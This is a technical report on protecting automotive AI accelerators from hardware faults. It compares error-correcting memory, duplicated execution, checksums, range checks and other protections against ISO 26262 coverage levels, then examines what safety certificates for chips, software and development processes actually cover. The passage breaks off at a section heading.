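Some engineers conclude from such figures that hardware faults contribute little to total risk. The evidence supports this conclusion for brief soft errors in a car's detector. The network's own misses are far more common even under optimistic assumptions, and none of the 2,400 random GPU faults in DriveAV caused a hazard. If fewer than 1% of faults change the output, as in most studies that Li and colleagues compiled, a chip would need more than ten faults per hour to match 10^8 FIT.

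This conclusion does not hold for every design, though. In the table, faults in unprotected weights at cruising altitude cause wrong outputs on nearly 40 times as many images as the network misses on its own. Hardware faults also account for a larger share of errors as the rest of the system improves. If a camera, a radar and a lidar rarely miss the same pedestrian, the combined system makes few mistakes, but a fault in a computer that all three share can still disable it.

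Others conclude that hardware faults need separate control, however small their share. Their best argument is that the remedies for a network's mistakes don't reduce hardware faults. More training images may help a network recognise people under umbrellas, but they won't prevent a flipped bit in a weight, and tests on fault-free hardware won't reveal one.

Some measures help with both. A tracker can fill a one-image gap whatever its cause, and DriveAV has a second network that detects drivable space and can compensate for a missed obstacle. The case for controlling the two separately is therefore weakest for brief perception errors. It is much stronger for faults in stored weights and permanent faults, which the tracker cannot always compensate for, and for planning and control, where few later steps can correct an error.

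## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

Correcting errors in memory and duplicating the calculation are the most dependable protections, but they take up chip area, time or energy. Methods that use fewer resources look for typical symptoms of a fault or limit its effects. In published tests, these methods prevented between about two thirds and 98% of the harm.

These results can be compared with the 60%, 90% and 99% levels of diagnostic coverage that ISO 26262 lists for common safety mechanisms. The comparison favors the methods because diagnostic coverage also includes permanent faults, while nearly all the experiments below injected one temporary bit flip at a time.

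### Error-correcting memory

A simple error-correcting code stores the data bits 1011, for example, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Check bit 1 covers positions 3, 5 and 7, check bit 2 covers 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 covers 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit is set so that the number of 1s in its group, including itself, is even, which gives the word 0110011. If a particle flips the bit in position 6, the number of 1s becomes odd in the groups of check bits 2 and 4, and adding 2 and 4 gives the position to correct. One more check bit, covering the whole word, makes it possible to distinguish a single flip from a double one.

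Such a code needs eight check bits for 64 data bits (12.5% more memory), but five for eight data bits (62.5% more). Its relative overhead is therefore much lower in a large memory with long words than in the small buffers inside processing elements, where Li and colleagues expect it to be very high.

Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, add a second step. When the code detects two flips in a weight, the circuit sets the weight to zero, which usually does little harm because most trained weights are close to zero anyway. They tested this on a LeNet with 80,680 parameters of 16 bits each, flipping every bit with a fixed probability:

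| Share of bits flipped | Accuracy without protection | With the code | With the code and zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 23.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.8% | 66.5% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 10%, at most two flips per weight | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.9% |

With 0.1% of bits flipped, fewer than 20 weights would contain two flips, but they lower the network's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Setting those weights to zero restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. The paper's headline gain of "more than 300%" comes from the last row, where the protected network still misclassifies over two thirds of the digits.

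All these error rates are far higher than radiation normally causes. At the 20.49 FIT per megabit assumed for Eyeriss, 0.01% of the bits would take about five billion hours to flip. Zeroing is therefore more useful for memories that run at very low voltage, or when one particle flips neighbouring bits. Adding zeroing to the code raises the area overhead only from 47% to 47.5%.

The code's coverage is 100% by design for one or two flips in a stored word, which is above the 99% level. But three flips can look like one, and the memory then changes a bit that was correct. The code also doesn't protect against a number that was already wrong when the chip stored it, or against a failure in the decoding circuit.

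### Duplicated and triplicated execution

Lockstep processors are the traditional way to catch errors in the calculation itself. *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) describes two processors that run the same program at most two clock cycles apart, while a circuit compares all their outputs. If the outputs differ, the system usually resets. This is acceptable for anti-lock brakes because the driver can still brake, but resetting a whole accelerator because one of its 128 processing elements made an error would be excessive. The program can instead compare results at regular checkpoints and, if they differ, return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the calculations from there.

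A chip can also run the calculation twice on the same circuits and compare the results. This saves area but takes at least twice as long, and the comparison may miss a stuck bit because it can produce the same wrong result both times. Three copies of the circuits with a majority vote can continue after an error in one copy without repeating the calculation, but they need at least three times the area.

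*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator for satellites that avoids most of this extra area. In its normal mode, the two halves of its array work on different parts of an image. For critical tasks such as collision avoidance, both halves do the same work one clock cycle apart, so that a single disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. The chip compares their outputs before storing them and repeats the current block if they differ. It also has three copies of the controller, whose outputs are decided by majority vote, and an error-correcting code that protects data and addresses on their way to memory.

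The researchers simulated the finished circuit at the level of logic gates and injected 100,000 single faults in each scenario. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result in memory. The redundant mode cut this by about 96%, to between 0.20% and 0.25%. This reaches the 90% level but not the 99% level, which would require a rate of about 0.07% or less. The remaining wrong results came from faults in the voting and error-correction circuits. A few other faults made the accelerator hang, which a watchdog timer could catch.

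Tedeschi and colleagues used a strict count, which included any wrong number in a layer's output even if the network's final answer would have been right. But they tested only temporary faults. A permanent fault, such as a stuck bit in one half, would typically make the halves disagree on every attempt, and the accelerator would repeat the same block until something stopped it.

The design takes 15% more area than the unprotected accelerator. On a typical convolution, the redundant mode lowers throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, compared with 5% and 11% in the normal mode. A small network that checks images for people takes 5.2 milliseconds instead of 2.9. In a layer with 64 input channels and 1-by-1 kernels, correcting an error by repeating a block takes 150 clock cycles, or 0.3 microseconds, which is negligible next to the 200 milliseconds in the earlier emergency-braking example.

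The experiments also show that the controller needs its own protection. Faults in an unprotected controller mostly caused wrong results rather than hangs, so a watchdog timer would not detect most of them. For example, a corrupted counter made the chip skip part of the work. Triplication and other additions make the controller 240% larger, but it still takes up only about 10% of the accelerator.

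Tedeschi and colleagues compare two designs that use spare computing units to handle permanent faults, FSA and HyCA. A built-in self-test finds broken processing elements, and the spares redo their work. Both designs need about 3% more area, although FSA can take up to 20% longer. The self-test runs only occasionally, so it can't detect soft errors or prevent wrong results between tests.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

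Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a checksum can verify a product without repeating the whole multiplication. Suppose an accelerator multiplies a matrix of activations A by a matrix of weights W:

A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], A × W = [19 22; 43 50].

A semicolon separates the rows. The chip first adds up the columns of A, which gives [4 6], and multiplies this row by W:

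[4 6] × W = [62 72].

These must equal the column sums of the product, and they do, because 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The chip checks the rows in the same way. The row sums of W are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which match the row sums of the product.

If a bit flip turns the 22 into 86, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, and the first row to 105 instead of 41. The error must be where that row and column cross. Both sums are too high by 64, so the chip subtracts 64 and recovers the 22.

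The two checks need 2n² extra multiplications for n-by-n matrices, compared with n³ for the product. This doubles the number of multiplications in the 2-by-2 example but adds only 0.8% for 256-by-256 matrices. One GPU implementation described by Tedeschi and colleagues keeps the matrices the same size by replacing their last row and column with checksums, which slightly reduces the network's accuracy.

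In integer arithmetic, these checks detect every error that affects only one number in the product, if the checking circuit works. They also detect many of the multi-value errors that neutrons cause in GPUs, although they can't always correct them, and they miss errors that cancel out. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance and can miss small errors.

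Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) point out in *ESupNNet* that checksums also don't automatically protect stored weights. If the 6 in W becomes a 7 before the calculation starts, the second column of the product adds up to 23 + 53 = 76. The column check also uses the wrong weight and predicts 4 × 7 + 6 × 8 = 76, so it misses the error. The row check can find it if the chip uses row sums of W stored before the change, because the first row of the product now adds up to 42 instead of 41. A manufacturer claiming high coverage therefore has to specify when the chip computes its checksums. ReLU, pooling and the control logic need separate protection.

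### Range checks and clipping

In 2017, Li and colleagues proposed a range detector based on their finding that harmful faults usually produce abnormally large activations. Engineers run the network on representative images, record the smallest and largest activation in each layer, and widen each range by 10% to avoid false alarms. In AlexNet's first layer, activations lay between −692 and 663, so the detector raises an alarm below −761 or above 729. The main processor checks one layer's results while the accelerator computes the next, so the check adds little delay.

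The researchers tested the detector with 180,000 single bit flips in AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN. On average, it caught 92.5% of the flips that changed the answer, which reaches the 90% level. But the estimated failure rates for Eyeriss show how much the result depends on the number format:

| Format | Failure rate without the detector | With the detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point | 8.55 FIT | 0.35 FIT | 96% |
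| 16-bit floating-point | 2.63 FIT | 0.79 FIT | 70% |

The 16-bit result reaches only the 60% level. The detector works better with 32-bit numbers because they have more unused range. Li and colleagues left out ConvNet and the two fixed-point formats with five integer bits because they expected poor results. One of those formats is the 16-bit one they used to represent Eyeriss in their study of its memories, so the detector's coverage on that chip is unknown. The result is even weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on 8-bit networks.

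The detector also raised unnecessary alarms for harmless faults, in 9.8% of all fault injections (2.2% according to the paper's introduction). If 1% of faults are harmful, 1,000 faults would cause about nine useful alarms and 98 unnecessary ones. This is tolerable because faults are rare. The published rate doesn't include alarms on unusual but fault-free images, which could be a bigger nuisance for a car that processes 108,000 images an hour.

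Ranger, a later method from the same research group, replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest allowed one instead of raising an alarm. If a fault turns a 3 into 10^38, Ranger might reduce it to 663. This is still wrong, but the network can often still produce the right output. In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues report that Ranger made eight networks between 3 and 50 times as resilient to temporary faults, which means it stopped between 67% and 98% of harmful faults. They also report no loss of accuracy and negligible extra computing time.

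Neither method detects a wrong value within the normal range, such as a 3 that becomes a 500 in AlexNet's first layer. If the car clips values without logging it, a permanent fault can also stay latent.

### Bounded activation functions

A network can also limit its activations by design. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, replaced ReLU with functions whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The hard sigmoid gives 0 for inputs up to −3, 1 for inputs from 3 upwards, and x/6 + 0.5 in between. The ordinary sigmoid is a smooth curve of similar shape. They trained three versions of a network that assigns every pixel of a road scene to a class, removed less important filters and converted the weights to 8 bits:

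| | ReLU | Hard sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed, average over all flips | 0.76% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Pixels changed, only where flips had an effect | 28.23% | 10.93% | 7.79% |
| Weighted overlap with the correct regions, no faults | 88.4% | 80.7% | 81.0% |
| Images per second | 22.7 | 19.8 | 0.59 |
| Energy per image | 0.29 J | 0.35 J | 9.73 J |
| Weights and other parameters | 0.32 million | 1.47 million | 1.38 million |

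The bounded functions reduced the average damage by 68% and 82%, which reaches the 60% level, but they also made the network noticeably less accurate even without faults. The sigmoid version is also very slow because the accelerator on the AMD KV260 board can't compute the sigmoid. The team measured speed and energy on the board but injected the faults in software, flipping one parameter bit at a time.

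The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because far more of the ReLU network's parameters could be removed before it became too inaccurate. The hard-sigmoid network has 4.6 times as many parameters, so particles would flip its bits about 4.6 times as often. If flipping any stored bit did the average damage for its network, the hard-sigmoid network would have about 45% more corrupted pixels per hour than the ReLU network, and the sigmoid network about 20% fewer.

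### A second network that checks the scores

ESupNNet adds a small network whose only input is the main network's final scores. In one example, a flipped bit made a digit-recognition network classify a 5 as a 7. Real sevens usually get their lowest score for "6", but here the score for "6" was among the highest. The second network learns such patterns from many fault-free and faulty runs and flags answers whose scores don't fit.

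Across five image classifiers, the second network caught 91.5% to 95.4% of the wrong answers caused by single bit flips in the parameters, enough to reach the 90% level. It increased the number of parameters by 0.32% to 1.13% and required no changes to the main network.

The drawback is that the second network also flagged between 2.6% and 12.0% of correct answers. At 30 images per second, that would be roughly one to four false alarms a second. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the parameters and repeating the calculation after an alarm, which would hardly be practical that often. The false alarms probably also explain why adding the second network lowered the accuracy of one classifier, MobileNetV3, from 93.2% to 87.2% when there were no faults. ResNet-50's accuracy rose slightly.

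Detection was still good at several error rates when the researchers flipped many bits at once, but they left out runs that produced infinite or undefined values, which simple filters can catch. They injected faults only into the main network's parameters, so the results don't cover control errors or faults in the second network.

### Hardening only the sensitive parts

Since a few bits cause most of the harm, engineers can save area by protecting only those. Li and colleagues considered three kinds of hardened latch:

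| Latch | Area compared with an ordinary latch | Error rate reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses particle strikes | 1.15 | 6.3 |
| Stores the value redundantly | 2 | 37 |
| Three copies with a vote | 3.5 | 1,000,000 |

Using the stronger latches for the high bits and weaker or ordinary ones elsewhere would cut the rate of harmful latch errors in AlexNet by a factor of 100. According to the researchers' model, this would increase latch area by about 20% with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 25% with 16-bit fixed-point numbers.

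A hundredfold reduction corresponds to the 99% level, but it applies only to the latches in the processing elements. With AlexNet in the fixed-point format, those latches cause an estimated 0.002 FIT of wrong answers, while the unprotected memories in Eyeriss cause about 3.2 FIT. Hardening the latches is therefore worthwhile only after the memories are protected. Which latches to harden also depends on the network and number format, so a software update could change which bits are critical.

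BinFI, a tool that Li and colleagues describe in their retrospective, finds critical bits without testing every bit. If an error in one bit changes the answer, a larger error in the same direction usually does too, so BinFI searches for the lowest harmful bit by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. It found 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical really were.

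Designers can also protect larger parts of a chip selectively. Tedeschi and colleagues cite Aphelios, an accelerator that duplicates critical logic such as the controller and recalculates only the most important outputs. This requires 30.6% more area, 33% more energy and 11% more time. Doran and Veljanovska propose executing only part of a network redundantly. In their example, a car accepts the answer "stop sign" only if a redundantly executed check confirms that the sign is octagonal. This can prevent braking for a stop sign that isn't there, but it doesn't help when the network misses a real one.

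*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) instead moves sensitive layers to a different chip. The study simulated five networks whose layers were divided between two accelerators, Eyeriss and SIMBA. With 10% of values corrupted, moving the sensitive layers raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 57.3%, which is still of little use in a car, and took 2.4% more time and 3.3% more energy. With 1% corrupted, the gain was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and even 1% is far more corruption than radiation normally causes.

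It is also unclear why moving a layer protects it, because Debnath and colleagues describe the same fault model for both accelerators. Their method doesn't detect or correct faults during operation, so it provides no diagnostic coverage. At best, it increases the share of harmless faults.

### Fault-aware training

Fault-aware training is also meant to make more faults harmless. During training, a program corrupts some weights or activations at random, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. A simple version sets a share of the weights to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any single weight. The finished network needs no extra circuits or computing time.

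Fault-aware training takes more time and energy than ordinary training, and it may make the network less accurate when there are no faults. A manufacturer that applies it to an already validated network must also repeat the validation. Tedeschi and colleagues add that training can't fully compensate for errors in the high bits. Fault-aware training therefore works best together with clipping.

For a safety calculation, engineers would have to inject faults into the retrained network and measure what share are now harmless. The benefit can be large. In the accelerator described earlier, with a failure rate of 500 FIT, a larger share of harmless faults was enough to reach the ASIL D target for the single-point fault metric (SPFM).

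### Combining protections

None of the low-overhead methods alone would bring that accelerator to ASIL D. Of its 500 FIT, 300 are dangerous. At its average detection rate of 92.5%, the range detector would leave 22.5 dangerous FIT undetected and give an SPFM of 95.5%, which is enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C. At the 70% detection rate measured for 16-bit floating-point numbers, the SPFM would be 82%, which is too low for ASIL B.

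Error-correcting memory and duplicated execution protect better together. Suppose 200 of the 300 dangerous FIT are in the memories and 100 are in the rest of the accelerator. If error correction handles 99.9% of the memory faults and duplication handles 96% of the others, 4.2 FIT remain (0.2 + 4). The SPFM is then 99.2%, just above the 99% required for ASIL D. This calculation assumes that duplication works as well against permanent faults as it did against the temporary ones in the Safe-NEureka experiment.

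Combining two low-overhead methods, the range detector and ESupNNet, might catch 99% of harmful faults, but a manufacturer would have to inject faults into the combined system to find out. If the range detector misses 7.5% of harmful faults, ESupNNet misses 7%, and their misses are independent, both would miss only about 0.5%. Their misses may not be independent, because both methods are good at spotting extreme values and a plausible wrong value may well escape both.

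The checking circuits can also develop latent faults, such as a comparator that always signals a match. The car can test for this at every start by feeding the comparator two different values and confirming that it raises an alarm.

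## What does a safety certificate for an AI product cover?

A safety certificate covers a particular item, such as a chip, an operating system or a development process, under a particular standard and usually at a set level. Published certificates for automotive AI chips don't cover a trained network, because the chip maker doesn't know which network a customer will run.

### A chip without a car

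ISO 26262 starts from a hazard in a particular vehicle, but a chip maker sells the same processor to many carmakers. The standard therefore lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context" (SEooC), a part that meets assumed safety requirements instead of those of a specific vehicle. For the accelerator in the earlier emergency-braking example, the chip maker might assume that a wrong output could violate an ASIL D safety goal, that the car can tolerate a wrong output for 200 milliseconds, and that the circuit board has a watchdog timer that reacts if the accelerator hangs.

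An assessor checks whether a chip meets its requirements if the maker's assumptions about how it will be used are true. The maker lists these assumptions in a safety manual, together with instructions such as which self-tests to run at every start. A company that builds the chip into a braking system must then show that the assumptions hold in the actual car. If one doesn't, the company has to change the system or show that the difference is harmless.

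The manual rests on a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). Engineers divide the chip into blocks, estimate how often each fails, decide which failures could be dangerous, and enter the coverage of the mechanism meant to catch them. For the accelerator with 500 FIT, of which 300 are dangerous, a much simplified analysis could look like this:

| Block | Dangerous FIT | Mechanism | Coverage | Remaining FIT |
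|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 200 | error-correcting code | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| Processing elements | 80 | duplicated execution | 96% | 3.2 |
| Control logic (faults that hang the chip) | 20 | watchdog on the circuit board | 99% | 0.2 |

The remaining 3.6 FIT give a single-point fault metric (SPFM) of 99.3%, enough for ASIL D. But the last row depends on the watchdog, which the chip maker doesn't supply. Without it, 23.4 FIT would remain and the SPFM would be 95.3%, enough only for ASIL B, even though the chip and its certificate would be the same.

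Chip makers usually give the full analysis only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, because it describes the chip's internal structure and weak points. Some simple parts are exceptions. For example, Texas Instruments publishes failure rates for a data-network chip. For a large AI processor, outsiders typically learn only the certified safety level, so they can't check what share of faults the maker counted as harmless, or why.

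### Nvidia's chips and software

The assessor TÜV SÜD examined Nvidia's Orin, a processor for driver assistance and automated driving, against the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. According to Nvidia's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*, the chip meets ASIL D requirements for systematic faults but only ASIL B requirements for random ones. TÜV SÜD assessed it as a safety element out of context (SEooC), according to a robotics forum post, *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*.

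Orin's ASIL D level for systematic faults concerns how carefully Nvidia designed the chip. Its ASIL B level for random failures requires an SPFM of only 90%, so a chip with 500 FIT could leave up to 50 FIT of dangerous faults uncovered, compared with 5 FIT at ASIL D. A carmaker that wants to use Orin for an ASIL D function therefore needs other parts to detect Orin's failures or take over from it.

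Hicok's *NVIDIA Xavier Achieves Industry First with Expert Safety Assessment* reports that Xavier, Orin's predecessor, reached a higher safety level for random failures, ASIL C. This doesn't show that Orin fails more often, since Nvidia may have assumed different uses for the two chips.

TÜV SÜD also found that the Orin circuit board and the platform combining it with the chip meet ASIL D requirements, but only in a concept assessment, which examines the planned safety design. The chip also passed a product assessment. The board can in principle reach a higher level than the chip because other components on the board can monitor the chip.

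Nvidia's DRIVE OS 5.2, an operating system for its automotive computers, includes TensorRT, a toolkit that runs trained networks. According to Nvidia's *Safe Travels*, TÜV SÜD considers this version suitable for uses up to ASIL B. In January 2025, TechPowerUp (2025) reported that version 6.0 conformed to ASIL D but that its certificate was pending. Neither result concerns the quality of the networks run on the software, because certified software can correctly run a bad pedestrian detector.

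| Assessed item | Standard | Systematic faults | Random hardware failures | Includes a trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier chip | ISO 26262 | ASIL D | ASIL C | no |
| Orin chip | ISO 26262 | ASIL D | ASIL B | no |
| DRIVE OS 5.2 | ISO 26262 | up to ASIL B | not applicable | no |

Auto Innovations reports that another assessor, TÜV Rheinland, assessed the safety of DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software, under the UN's vehicle rules. DRIVE AV uses neural networks, but this separate assessment doesn't extend the chip's ISO 26262 levels to them.

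A certificate also doesn't automatically cover related products. Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and other machines, belongs to the same chip family, but a reply on Nvidia's developer forum rules out safety certification for it and directs users who need a certificate to the automotive version (*Functional safety (SIL Levels) plans for Jetson AGX Orin beyond automotive*).

In a product brief, NVIDIA (2026) describes the development process for the industrial version of its newer Thor generation as "compliant" with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D but only "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. In a developer brochure, NVIDIA calls the automotive version's operating system "safety certifiable", which means that an assessor could certify it in future.

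### Who checks the assumptions?

Nvidia can check for itself whether its partners follow the safety manual. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited it to inspect hardware against the manual and a set of "SEooC System Integrator Safety Requirements". ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classifies Nvidia as a second-party inspector, which means it has an interest in the products it inspects, and lists document review as the inspection method.

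The accreditation also covers AI safety under ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive AI document, but as a separate type of inspection. A partner could therefore pass the hardware inspection without submitting its network for an AI inspection. The accreditation shows only what Nvidia is competent to inspect, not how often partners ask for both inspections.

### Mobileye's certificate for a process

On 22 October 2026, TÜV SÜD issued its first inspection certificate for the development of automatic emergency braking to Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The standard was ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD audited the development process and the measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, including risks from the limits of sensors and perception.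 Mobileye's chief safety officer, Almog Shany, said the audit covered reproducible processes, systematic risk assessment and clear responsibilities.

Such an audit can establish that Mobileye has a procedure for finding out whether its network misses pedestrians when the sun is low, but not how often the network misses them. Networks developed through the same process can perform differently, and ISO 21448 sets no limit on misses.

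An earlier assessment also concerned the organisation more than the product. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD issued a "formal recommendation" for Mobileye's safety management system for cars that drive themselves under defined conditions, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. A Mobileye page uses "certifies" in its title but "recommendation" in its text.

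Mobileye's self-driving system will also contain a Linux operating system from Elektrobit. I-Connect007's *Elektrobit, Mobileye Announce Collaboration for Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* reports that a third assessor, TÜV Nord, gave that software a positive assessment as an SEooC for ASIL B and SIL 2. The carmaker has to combine all these results.

### Letting a monitor carry the requirement

If nobody can certify the network, engineers can assign the safety requirement to another component. Under ISO 26262, for example, they can split an ASIL D requirement so that a conventionally developed monitor meets ASIL D and the network needs only ordinary quality management.

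A network may plan the movements of a robot arm while a separate safety controller stops the arm whenever a laser scanner detects a person within a metre. The safety argument then depends on the scanner, the controller and the brakes. Poor training or a flipped bit could cause the network to plan a dangerous movement, but the controller would still stop the arm. The manufacturer needs to know how often the network fails only to judge how often the machine will stop.

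Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a related architecture for the technology company Hitachi. A network trained by trial and error planned the path of a simulated robot arm, which had to move a workpiece without hitting a worker. According to its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), the institute surrounded the network with protective and monitoring measures and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure made the system safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The measures sometimes intervened when the network would have finished safely, but Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

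A robot arm can usually stop safely, whereas a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may cause a collision. A monitor for emergency braking also needs its own way to detect pedestrians, because if it only reads the network's output, it can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from an empty road.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) found in a driving simulator that a tracker gives the monitor some independent information. Their monitor raises an alarm if the detector's confidence in a pedestrian within 30 metres is too low in more than 10% of images. The detector broke this rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

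With so few failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. In the two missed cases, the detector had classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang propose a rule that forbids classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. In a simulator, the monitor can look up whether the object is a pedestrian, but on the road it would need another sensor or a second detector to check.

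The monitor must also be independent of the hardware it checks. If it runs on the same processor, a power or clock fault can disable both. A separate microcontroller avoids this, but its software still can't detect a person if a faulty chip sends it no data.

### What the SMIRK safety case claims

Companies rarely publish a complete safety argument, or safety case, for a neural network. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that brakes for pedestrians, along with its code and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator.

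SMIRK's radar first checks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A CNN with about 7.5 million parameters then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a "safety cage" determines whether to accept the result. The cage contains simple rules, for example that a pedestrian can't be in midair, and an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and reconstructs the relevant part of the image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike those in the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake.

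The main claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements under narrow conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues support it with 34 documents and other items covering the requirements, data, training, testing and use in the car. Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images, showing people and objects that were not in the training data:

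| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The network met the limit on false detections only with the cage, which also made it miss about 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. That miss rate is still within the 7% limit set by the requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the method they followed, not from a calculation of how many collisions would be tolerable. In their hazard analysis, they rated a missed pedestrian as easy for the driver to control, by braking, and rated sudden braking for no reason as very hard to control.

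They also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path. SMIRK braked in all 25 and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit them. SMIRK never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in 13 further scenarios.

This is good evidence that SMIRK works in its simple simulated world, but SMIRK is not an example of a conventional monitor making the network's errors harmless, because the cage depends partly on another network and can only prevent braking. It can't help when the CNN misses a pedestrian.

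The safety case contains no analysis of random hardware failures, which is understandable for a system without a real chip. It has no failure rates, SPFM or fault-injection tests, and it leaves the wider functional-safety work to a process outside the argument. Two items are related to hardware failures. One is a requirement that the data include the effects of known system failures, but the scripts that generated the images varied only who or what appeared and how it moved. The other is a claim that the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK will run. For a real car, that claim would have to cover the embedded chip and its number format.

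Hardware faults could affect SMIRK in a way that the accuracy tests don't reveal. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in all later images. If a soft error disturbed the autoencoder while it processed a single image, SMIRK might never brake for the pedestrian in that image, even after the error had disappeared.

### Division of labour or a gap?

Assessing the parts separately makes sense because a chip maker can't test every network that customers might run, and a carmaker can't inspect every circuit in a processor. The safety manual lists what the carmaker must add. If the chip maker counts every uncorrected fault as dangerous, the remaining failure rate is valid for any network.

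The argument against assessing parts separately is that every assessor may do good work while nobody examines how the parts affect each other. TÜV SÜD's assessment of Orin covers hardware faults but not any particular network. Its audit of Mobileye covers the development of a braking function under a standard that leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262. SMIRK's safety case covers a particular network but assumes working hardware. None of the three includes a test of what a particular network does when the chip it runs on fails.

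Separate assessment is therefore sufficient when the chip's protections or an independent monitor control the fault whatever the network does. If the safety argument relies on the network to absorb faults, or on a monitor to recognise the wrong outputs they cause, the system builder has to test the network, chip and monitor together. The published certificates don't show whether any builder has done so.

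## Where do the standards' numbers and the measured numbers fail to meet?

The standards limit hazardous failures per hour in a complete system, whereas most experiments measure how often a given fault changes a network's output. Beam tests come closest because they give a rate in FIT (failures per billion hours), so their results are the best to try converting into the standards' terms.

### From 34.3 FIT to a safety metric

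In its beam test, the boat detector had 34.3 FIT of silent corruptions at sea level. Suppose a car used the same processor and program for an ASIL D function. To get down to 10 FIT, the target for the whole system, a safety mechanism would have to detect

1 − 10/34.3 ≈ 71%

of these failures. If the processor may use only 1 FIT of the system's budget, it would have to detect 97%. At the altitude of Lake Titicaca, where the rate was 308.6 FIT, the figures are 97% and 99.7%.

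The calculation treats all the failures as violations of one safety goal, but they include both missed obstacles and false detections. A missed obstacle violates a goal such as "brake for obstacles", while a false detection violates "do not brake without a reason", which needs its own calculation. If missed obstacles made up half of the 34.3 FIT, detecting 42% of those failures would be enough to reach 10 FIT for the first goal.

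The single-point fault metric (SPFM) can't be calculated because its denominator is the rate of all faults in safety-related hardware, including those with no visible effect, and the beam test counted only visible failures. If a safety mechanism leaves 1 FIT uncovered, the SPFM is 98% for a processor with 50 FIT of faults in total, which misses the ASIL D target, and 99.8% for one with 500 FIT, which meets it. The latent-fault metric can't be calculated for the same reason. The beam test also leaves out permanent faults from wear.

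### Accuracy after a fault and failures per hour

Most published results don't include a rate of failure over time. Cano-Páez and colleagues judge their error detector by the share of wrong answers it catches on research image datasets, and Tyagi and colleagues calculate the expected accuracy after a soft error. To turn such results into failures per hour, engineers also need to know how many bits are exposed, how often each one flips and how much of the time it holds data in use.

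These quantities can matter more than the sensitivity of the circuit. Jonckers and colleagues found that up to about 2.5% of flips in the accumulators changed LeNet's answer on handwritten digits. A systolic array with 256 columns has 256 accumulators of 32 bits each, or 8,192 bits. At the 20.49 FIT per megabit assumed for Eyeriss, they would have 0.16 FIT of flips and at most 0.004 FIT of wrong answers. An engineer who ranked the parts by sensitivity alone would protect the accumulators first, although a megabyte of unprotected weight memory would cause 40 times as many wrong answers even if only 0.1% of its flips were harmful.

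The time in use is also easy to get wrong. Tyagi and colleagues' model assumes that a chip's circuits are always busy, but the fully connected layers in their tests used only 74% of the hardware on average. When they entered the actual figure, their estimate came within 4% of the simulated value.

### Coverage measured with single flips

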